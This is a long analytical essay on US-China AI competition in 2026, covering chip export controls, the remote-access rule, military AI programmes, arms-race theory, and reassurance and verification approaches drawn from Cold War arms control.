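American technology shares fell after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reported that the White House accused the company of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and threatened sanctions. Moonshot said its gains came from changes to the model's architecture. If the accusation was right, K3 was weaker evidence of independent Chinese progress than it first appeared, and blocking access to American models would slow the development of its successor.

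On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. These include the weights and source code of models that have at least two trillion parameters and were trained on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. K3 meets the size threshold. China's Commerce Ministry called the revision routine, said it was not aimed at any country, and noted that other major economies already had such controls.

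That account is partly right. China has revised its list of controlled technologies regularly since 2001, and it proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies had to start registering exports immediately, before the rules were final, which had never happened before. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes an earlier reaction in 2020, when China added algorithms to the list after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business.

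The United States set a more recent precedent in June 2026. According to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign citizens from using two of its strongest models, and later withdrew the order. With its draft restrictions on AI exports, China may have been following the American example, protecting an industry whose technology was now worth copying, or keeping dangerous hacking tools from criminals. It is unclear from the draft which motive mattered most.

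### The remote-access rule and the summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. The Beijing summit in May produced no signed document on AI. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and to hold a first AI dialogue in November. But Trump ruled out slowing down. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

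On 16 November, three days before the third summit, in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres outside China. These companies could not buy the best Nvidia chips, so for years they had rented them abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, less than 1 percent of what Huawei has at Horinger. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on that scale have until February 2027 to get permission.

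The US Commerce Department had earlier advised that its controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that supplying China this way has been illegal since 2023. That is likely to surprise many companies in the region, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

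China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks. Xi then greeted Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen, and the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

The rule may have had little to do with anything China had just done. Chen Hong, a Shanghai scholar, blamed domestic pressure and a struggle between departments, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

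The scandal explains the timing of the restrictions better than their content. In January, ten months before Huang resigned, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to restrict remote access. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back related restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Huang had been the best-known opponent of the controls, and when he resigned, officials who had long wanted a stricter policy got their way.

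### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

U.S. export controls cut off Chinese companies that train AI models from the best chips, but also removed the strongest foreign competitor to Chinese chipmakers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University interviewed in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), expects the controls to slow innovation in AI and calls them "great news" for Chinese chipmakers.

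The best evidence that chip restrictions slowed Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A chip shortage also makes it hard to serve customers once a model is finished. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* quotes a 2025 post in which Moonshot acknowledged that its model Kimi K2 was very slow.

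The remote-access rule may have a larger effect. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Zhipu's next flagship model, planned for November, was also late, but the rule can hardly be the reason because it took effect only on the 19th of that month. One of the newspaper's unnamed sources attributed part of the delay to American safeguards against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says those safeguards hurt updates to existing models soonest, while a shortage of computing power hurts the large training runs behind new ones.

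Chinese companies also appear to be adapting to the pressure. Moonshot now plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. Zhipu released a smaller model instead of its delayed flagship and says that a new design lets the smaller model match others three or four times its size. Mint suggests that the shortage even encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, because foreign firms with Nvidia chips could then run the models for them. If so, the controls made it easier for Americans to inspect Chinese models.

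The controls slow Chinese developers but also spur growth in China's protected home market, and which effect matters more depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose that without controls Chinese developers would have 100 units of computing power, doubling every year, and that the controls cut this to 25 but raise growth to two and a half times a year. The controls would then leave the developers with less computing power for about six years, and more after that. Someone who expects the next three years to be decisive should therefore favour the controls, while someone who expects decades of rivalry has reason to worry about them.

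The real figures are unknown, and Chinese chipmaking would have grown somewhat even without the controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They observe that, "at any rate in public", China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing, and that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it offered to sell China the H200 chip. They worry that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

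China's reluctance to buy American chips is stronger evidence for their view than its public statements. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and wanted it first, would buy every good chip it could and pursue self-sufficiency later. China put self-sufficiency first, which makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and fears dependence more than delay.

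The evidence on the other side is mostly about companies. The leaders of several Chinese laboratories say they want to build AGI, and in September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters, several times the size of K3. Companies can pursue superintelligence while their government focuses on factories and exports, but if a company got close, the government could take over the project or direct more chips to it.

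The Chinese state has also begun to treat AI as a strategic asset. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Bank of China plan to invest a trillion yuan and a Reuters report that the authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The money is for the AI industry in general, so the plan is weak evidence about any pursuit of superintelligence. The travel advice and the draft export controls of October 2026 are a bigger problem for Rendall and colleagues, who cite an absence of secrecy and control, because these measures are early forms of both.

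China's shortage of chips makes its conduct harder to interpret, because a China that wanted to race but lacked the computing power would also concentrate on efficiency, practical uses and its own chip industry. Its present conduct is therefore better evidence that it is not racing now than that it would hold back if it had as many chips as the United States. Rendall and colleagues are probably right that the Chinese government is not racing yet, but that could change if it gets more chips.

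### The case for American acceleration whatever China intends

Many supporters of a faster American programme would say that this debate doesn't matter. McNamara thought that Soviet intentions were irrelevant as long as the United States could retaliate, and supporters could make a similar argument about AI. Chinese companies are several months behind the American frontier whether or not their government is racing. If the United States slowed down alone, the companies would catch up, and whoever governed China in ten years would inherit what they had built.

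*Against racing to AGI* sets out the case for racing in order to reject it. Altman and Amodei have both said that a democratic future depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He also argued that speed can help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems safe, while one with a rival close behind cannot. The models of AI races partly support this, since developers that are far ahead can often be careful without being overtaken.

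Rendall and colleagues reply that the argument assumes the government would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. They say it also assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Americans would not misuse a monopoly on it.

Chinese developers learn from American models, so when an American company moves faster, it also speeds them up. Acceleration may then give both countries dangerous systems sooner without lengthening the American lead much. Better protection against copying and theft would lengthen it more directly, as would the chip controls, at least for some years. The case for keeping a lead whatever China intends is fairly strong, but it supports maximum speed only if moving faster is what preserves that lead.

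### Where misperception is documented

Researchers can document a misperception only if they can show what a side believed and that the belief was wrong. They can do this for few of the moves since 2016, because the private records are still closed.

| Step | Supposed misreading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's cost figure, 2025 | The price of one training run was the cost of catching up | Documented, since DeepSeek had listed what the figure left out |
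| Trump on the American lead, September 2026 | The lead was between one and two years | Documented as a statement well above most estimates, but it may have been a boast |
| Chip controls, 2022 | China exaggerated the American wish to hold it back | Alleged, and Sullivan's speech supports China's reading |
| Call for a "Manhattan Project-like program", 2024 | China was racing to AGI | Alleged, with little evidence that China was |
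| Subsidiaries rule, 2025 | China took the closing of a loophole for malice | Alleged, since angry words before a negotiation may not show what officials thought |

The best-documented error was the belief, mainly among investors, that DeepSeek had built frontier AI for a few million dollars. If that had been true, American companies could have cut their budgets, but they raised them.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues more broadly that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress, and warns against repeating the mistake of the Manhattan Project. Some observers have overestimated it, but others have underestimated it. R1 and K3 shook the stock market because investors had not expected them.

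Beijing may have read the remote-access rule correctly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that officials there realised divisions within the Trump administration were driving the latest controls. She thought Chinese officials should therefore stay on good terms with Trump and not reimpose their controls on rare earths, which would end the truce. That advice would make less sense if the whole administration were committed to the rule.

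## Reactions in military AI

The American and Chinese armed forces run their own AI programmes, separate from the chips and models that companies sell. An army that buys drones for a war over Taiwan has a particular rival in mind, which should make its motives easier to identify. But both armies are also studying the war in Ukraine, and each might have bought many of the same drones if the other did not exist.

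### The Third Offset and "intelligentized" warfare

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the US Secretary of Defense, launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy. It aimed to use new technology, including AI and autonomous weapons, to restore a military advantage that China and Russia were eroding. The first offset had relied on nuclear weapons and the second on precision-guided weapons.

*Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016) links China's plan to modernise its forces by 2020 to the Gulf War of 1991, which had shown what American precision weapons could do. The Chinese build-up that narrowed the gap, and to which Hagel was responding, was therefore partly a reaction to American weapons.

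Chinese military writers noticed the strategy quickly. One professor at a People's Liberation Army (PLA) academy called it "Cold War thinking". Two others doubted that the United States could keep its lead for long, since technology spreads easily.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Very few appeared before 2015, when interest began to grow quickly. Ninety of the 140 mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The most cited article was about AlphaGo, which its authors thought could transform military decision-making. One of them, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University, wrote elsewhere that an army that fell behind in machinery or information technology could catch up later, but one that fell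 behind in AI might never do so, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

Anyone who accepts Hu's argument has to react to American plans before those plans produce weapons. But officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of these articles, and many of them stood to gain from a larger programme. The claim that China "urgently needs to catch up" came from an employee of a state-owned military electronics company. A few writers disagreed, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

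The PLA calls its goal "intelligentization". According to Kania (2021), its leaders believe that warfare is moving from an "informatised" form, which depends on information networks, to an "intelligentised" one, in which AI will matter as much as those networks do now. According to a Hoover Institution paper, China's reaction to the Third Offset shaped the PLA's priorities for innovation. In its Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025, quoted in CNA (2025), China stated that "future wars will be uncrewed and intelligent". RAND (2026) calls intelligentization a top priority of Xi Jinping and part of a plan to match or surpass the American military by mid-century.

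Fear of falling behind only partly explains China's pursuit of military AI. A report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. The PLA was also already moving from machinery to information networks, and AI was a natural next step. The Third Offset probably made that step more urgent, but China would very likely have taken it anyway.

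The evidence that China reacted to Project Maven is thinner. In 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who had championed the Third Offset, set up the Pentagon's Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team to run Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Chinese theorists also write about "algorithmic warfare", which CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* calls an interesting parallel with Work's phrasing. The shared term suggests that they read American work closely, but it doesn't show that Maven changed what China built.

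### Replicator and Chinese mass

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. She said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, "which is mass: more ships, more missiles, more people", as The Japan Times (2023) reported. By her account, the United States was using AI to answer Chinese ships and missiles. Someone who compared only the two countries' AI programmes would miss such a reaction.

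That month American commanders in the Pacific began to use the word "Hellscape" for a Taiwan Strait full of drones. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) describes China's response. A defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated the idea "should prepare to burn in hell", and the PLA's main media outlet called the United States a "paper tiger". Chinese military experts took the plan much more seriously. They suggested laser weapons on ships, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines, all of which would counter the drones without requiring China to build a similar drone force.

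Some Chinese observers also suspected that the United States wanted to draw China into expensive countermeasures. If they were right, a large Chinese reaction would mean the American programme had succeeded, and China would do better to respond cheaply or wait.

Waiting had some merit, because Replicator struggled to meet its targets. The Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, has since absorbed it. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as the largest one-year increase for any defence programme. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production,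 Hegseth says* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that the department would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions later.

China has been moving the same way. The Strategic Studies Institute of the US Army War College summarises a March 2026 article in the PLA's newspaper about "winning by quantity" with swarms of cheap drones. The Asia Society (2026) notes that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training requirements. However, Lau, in *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade*, cites analysts who thought the United States was doing what China had done first, so China may not be copying Replicator.

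### Lessons from Ukraine

The United States and China may both be learning from the war in Ukraine rather than reacting to each other. In 2023 analysts told Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post that the US Replicator programme built on lessons from the war. China Brief's *Autonomous Battlefield* describes Chinese military experts drawing lessons from it about drones and autonomous systems. If cheap drones can destroy tanks and ships, any army that can afford them will want drones and defences against them, whoever its rival is.

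Richardson's equations can distinguish this kind of parallel arming from a reaction. A lesson from someone else's war raises *g* and *h*, the motives that do not depend on the rival's forces. Suppose the war raises both from 10 to 15 and each side's fatigue coefficient is 1. If neither side reacts to the other, each goes from 10 units of arms to 15. If each reacts with a coefficient of 0.8, each goes from 50 to 75. The same lesson adds five times as much when the two sides react to each other, because each responds to the other's new drones as well as to Ukraine's.

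An outsider who knew only that the United States and China were both expanding their drone forces could not tell whether they were responding to each other or to the war. Comparing them with countries outside their rivalry would help. If those countries have expanded their drone forces as fast, in proportion to their budgets, the war is probably a sufficient explanation. Rivalry becomes more likely if the United States and China have expanded theirs much faster.

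China's plan for "uncrewed and intelligent" wars came out before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so that invasion cannot explain everything. Wood cites three researchers at a Chinese aerospace institute who thought that Russian jamming of Ukraine's satellite navigation, in the fighting that began in 2014, had pushed the United States towards more intelligent systems. They attributed an American programme to a war in Europe, though they could have treated it simply as a move against China.

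The evidence also differs somewhat between observers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge. They think smaller wars probably speed up military AI competition by showing what works. They think this could make war between great powers more likely, depending partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

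China and the United States have explored opposite uses for similar drones. According to China Brief, the PLA relied heavily on drones in simulated Taiwan operations that ended with airdrops in support of an invasion. The US Hellscape concept would use drones to stop such an invasion. The same drone could serve either purpose, so neither country learns much about the other's aims from its drone purchases.

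### Does the spending amount to an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with weapons. Scharre took the definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of at least two countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic forces. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

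Scharre's main evidence was an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. The request for 2027 is far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) asks for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy":

| Item | Request | Share of the $1,450 billion total |
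|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | 3.7% |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | 3.2% |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details secret) | $2.4 billion | 0.2% |
| AI "pace-setting projects" | $0.5 billion | less than 0.1% |

The three AI items come to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the total, nearly five times the share in 2020. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figure covered only research and development, while the new one is mostly for data centres and computing equipment.

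Congress has not approved this money. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that all $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package outside the regular budget, and that the House has proposed only $60 billion for the package, mainly for munitions and current conflicts. The Senate's regular spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

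Whether the United States passes Wallace's test for total spending therefore depends on Congress. The full request is 42 percent larger than the 2026 budget, which implies a 2026 budget of about $1,020 billion.

| What Congress approves for 2027 | Total | Growth before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The full request | $1,450 billion | 42% |
| The regular request and the House's $60 billion | $1,160 billion | about 14% |
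| The regular request alone | $1,100 billion | about 8% |

With inflation at 3 percent, real growth would be about 38, 10 or 5 percent. Growth of 38 percent would be extraordinary, 10 percent is on Wallace's threshold, and 5 percent is normal. Even the 38 percent might be a single jump, since Hegseth calls the money for autonomous systems a one-time investment.

Wallace's definition also requires China's spending to surge. China's official defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year in the 2020s, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. Many outsiders think the official figure is too low, and China does not publish what it spends on military AI.

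The American increase also has mixed causes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names Russia, Iran and North Korea along with China, and says that American operations in 2026 exposed a shortage of munitions. The $350 billion package also includes $36 billion mostly for repairing barracks and other buildings.

So Scharre's conclusion still holds under Wallace's definition, though his remark that AI spending was nowhere near large enough is no longer sufficient to support it. The definition is also poor at detecting a race in one technology. If a country spent 0.7 percent of its budget on AI and doubled that amount every year for three years, its total spending would grow by only about 1.6 percent a year as a result. Wallace's definition would not class that growth as abnormal, although a rival watching the AI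 programme might be alarmed.

Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and he thought it could be harmful. He gave the example of poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered without either side gaining much.

### How Chinese analysts describe the competition

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, describes the rivalry in terms that an American believer in the spiral model would recognise. Qi writes that both countries fear falling behind, that each treats the other's new deployments as pressure to spend as much or more, and that they could "win the race but lose security".

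Qi adds that this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because both countries hope AI will change the military balance in their favour, not just preserve it. If so, each is motivated by greed as well as fear, and reassurance would remove only some of its reasons for arming.

Chinese officials blamed the United States more firmly. In March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) quotes his call for human control of all AI weapons. In the ministry's text of his remarks, he warned that the dystopia of the film *The Terminator* could come true. Two months later the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put their most advanced AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", a phrase quoted in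 Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026).

China's calls for restraint do not mean it plans to hold back. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a United Nations meeting in June that military AI was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Outsiders also cannot easily check what China does in practice. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that it is unclear which AI models the PLA uses, though at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips.

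### Reacting in speed

In 2016, Robert Work described the hardest problem, which arises if a rival hands decisions to machines that make them faster than people can, "even if they're bad". A country that keeps people in charge may fear losing before they can act, so it automates too. Neither country ends up faster than the other, and both have less control. Scharre calls this an "arms race in speed". Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and American writers have called a similar idea "hyperwar".

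Removing a human approval step or a month of testing saves money, so rising costs, which Wohlstetter expected to stop a missile race, do little to limit the race in military AI. Such changes are also hard to observe, because the same drone may or may not wait for an officer's permission, depending on its software. Each side therefore has to react mainly to what it expects the other to do.

Each side expects the other to be careless. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that Russia and China would probably field systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. Jiang's remarks suggest that Chinese officials expect the same recklessness from the United States. In October 2026 Hegseth asked officials which rules could be "signed away" to adopt new technology faster. He was complaining about bureaucracy, but a Chinese listener could not know which rules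 would be dropped.

Formal American policy still requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. Armies also have their own reasons for caution, since officers do not want a weapon that may attack the wrong target. Faster decisions help little if they are poor enough. Scharre thought people and machines together would make the best decisions, so an army that automated too much out of fear could weaken itself.

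Researchers can show that armies cut tests more easily than they can show that a rival made them do it. The US military completed only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem in the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. In April 2000 that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the missing tests. Competition with China could add to such pressure, but the Osprey shows that domestic schedules can be enough to make a military cut tests.

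When both sides shorten their decision time equally, neither gains a speed advantage, but a mistaken strike can become more likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that each side gets ten false warnings of an attack a year. An officer who has ten minutes to check a warning mistakenly orders a strike once in 1,000 false warnings, and one who has a single minute does so once in 50. The chance of at least one mistaken strike in a year is about 2 percent if both sides allow ten minutes, and about 33 percent if both allow one.

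The warnings may also stop being independent. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* summarises proposals by experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, who describe a defensive AI system that responds automatically to suspicious activity. In their scenario, the other country mistakes the response for a deliberate attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. Automated trading has caused similar accidents in financial markets, making prices collapse within minutes. Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no authority above the United States and China could halt their weapons.

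## Ways to keep one side's move from provoking the next

No higher authority can halt the competition between the United States and China, so they have to restrain it themselves. In earlier rivalries, governments tried to change what the other side believed about their own aims, or agreed on limits that both sides could check. For AI, people have also proposed slowing development, or threatening to sabotage a rival that gets too far ahead. Many American officials would rather keep a lead large enough that Chinese reactions matter less. Each approach works only if the two sides can see certain things about each other.

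| Approach | How it acts on the loop | What has to be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Reassurance | Changes what the rival infers about motives | A sacrifice that a greedy state would not make |
| Verified limits | Cap each side's moves and show that both are keeping to the cap | Enough of any forbidden activity to make cheating risky |
| Pacing | Slows the moves, so there is less to react to | How fast the other side is developing now, including models it has not released |
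| Threatened sabotage | Makes a bid for dominance look unprofitable | How close the rival is to a decisive capability, and where its computers are |
| Keeping a lead | Leaves the loop running but makes the rival's moves less dangerous | The size of the lead |

### Costly signals and small steps

A government that calls itself peaceful gives its rival little evidence, because a greedy government would say the same. A costly signal is informative because a state with hostile aims would have to give up too much to imitate it.

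In an invented example, a rival's trust is worth 4 points to a security seeker and 6 to a greedy state, which plans to exploit it. A security seeker loses 1 point for each tank division it gives up, while a greedy state loses 3 because it wanted the tanks for an attack. Giving up one division doesn't show which kind of state is making the offer, since a greedy state would accept losing 3 points to gain 6. A greedy state would lose 9 points by giving up three, so only a security seeker would do it. Even a security seeker would lose more than it gained by giving up five. A useful concession has to fall between these limits, and a government that does not know what its rival fears can easily concede too little or too much.

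In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed building trust gradually through what he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. A state announces a small step in advance and takes it on schedule, whether or not the rival has done anything in return. It invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing, continues for a while without a response, and takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates. The state keeps its nuclear forces throughout and resists any attempt to take advantage of it. Without the announcement, the rival might miss the step or see it as a sign of weakness.

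President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too. The Soviet press printed his speech. Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated these months as an experiment in Osgood's method. The experiment was poorly controlled, because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both governments, and both had recently finished large series of tests, so they gave up little by stopping. The steps reduced tension and fallout but did not slow the competition in missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had built more than a thousand intercontinental missiles.

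### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev's first concessions gave up too little to persuade Washington. In 1985, soon after he became Soviet leader, he stopped deploying new medium-range missiles in Europe, and that August he began a halt in nuclear testing that lasted until February 1987. The Reagan administration called the halt propaganda and went on testing.

Gorbachev gave up much more in his later concessions. Under a December 1987 treaty on medium- and shorter-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors moved in beside a Soviet missile factory to monitor what left it. In 1988 Gorbachev agreed to leave Afghanistan, and that December he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. He also promised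 to withdraw river-crossing equipment. An army needs tanks and river-crossing equipment much more to invade Western Europe than to defend the Soviet Union, so these cuts were good evidence of his aims.

American opinion of the Soviet Union changed slowly. In Moscow in 1988, Reagan said his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era, but President Bush still spent the first months of 1989 reviewing whether to trust Gorbachev.

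A sceptic could reply that the Soviet Union was going broke and would have rearmed once it recovered. Poverty probably explains why Gorbachev wanted to spend less, but not as well why he gave up the forces most useful for attack or let in inspectors. Still, the Soviet Union lost its allies in 1989 and broke up in 1991, and although this was mostly for reasons other than his concessions, a Chinese leader who has studied that history may conclude that reassurance is dangerous.

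Military AI is hard to separate from civilian AI, because the same model can write software for a bank or an army. Chinese companies have recently taken some steps that could reassure foreigners. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of the model's most serious risks, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Of 857 models that one analysis counted between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

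A company gives up little by publishing a safety report, so the report is a weak signal. Moonshot's change is a stronger signal because it makes the product less useful to some customers and outsiders can test for it, though only in the model that Moonshot released. Moonshot may also have aimed the change at the Chinese government, which is planning an AI law, rather than at Washington.

### Limits that satellites could check

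In 1972, American and Soviet negotiators agreed to limit weapons that their satellites could count. Their interim agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers (silos and submarine tubes) but not the number of warheads. Each side would check compliance with its own satellites and other equipment, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide weapons from it.

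Satellite monitoring worked fairly well for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was far inland. The Soviet Union said that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. By then the Americans had been complaining for six years, and the Soviet Union had gained little from the radar and lost a good deal of trust. The main weakness of the 1972 limits was that they let both countries put more warheads on each missile.

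The treaty against biological weapons, which countries also began signing in 1972, had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Satellites could photograph its buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

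Without inspections, the Soviet Union also could not verify American compliance. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, but many people in the Soviet programme assumed that the Americans were lying. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found them idle. Inspections in the 1970s would have removed one reason people gave for working on the Soviet programme, though they might not have stopped it.

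### Verifying limits on AI

A limit on AI would probably have to limit computing power, since chips are easier to count than ideas. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the models they are training. The chips' owner would declare the purpose of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the snapshots matched. They could check only a sample. If 5 percent of the snapshots came from a forbidden run, checking 60 at random would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

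This catches cheating only on chips the inspectors know about. On ChinaTalk's figures, a hidden store as large as Huawei's data centre at Horinger would be about 3 percent of China's total computing power, which is less than the difference between outside estimates of that total. To find hidden chips, inspectors would need records of chip production and sales, access to data centres in third countries, and probably informants. Training methods also improve, so a fixed limit on computing power would permit a more capable model every year.

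*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more hopeful about inspections. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked best under those conditions. This description fits a secret government project but not the present industry, where the companies closest to superintelligence use the same data centres and staff to serve ordinary customers.

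In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who advises the US government on AI risk, told Shapira that no existing technology would let the United States confirm with confidence that China had paused AI development. He still expects a deadly AI accident to lead Trump and Xi to order a halt. They would then need verification tools immediately, which is a good reason to build them now. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification, although they are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm.

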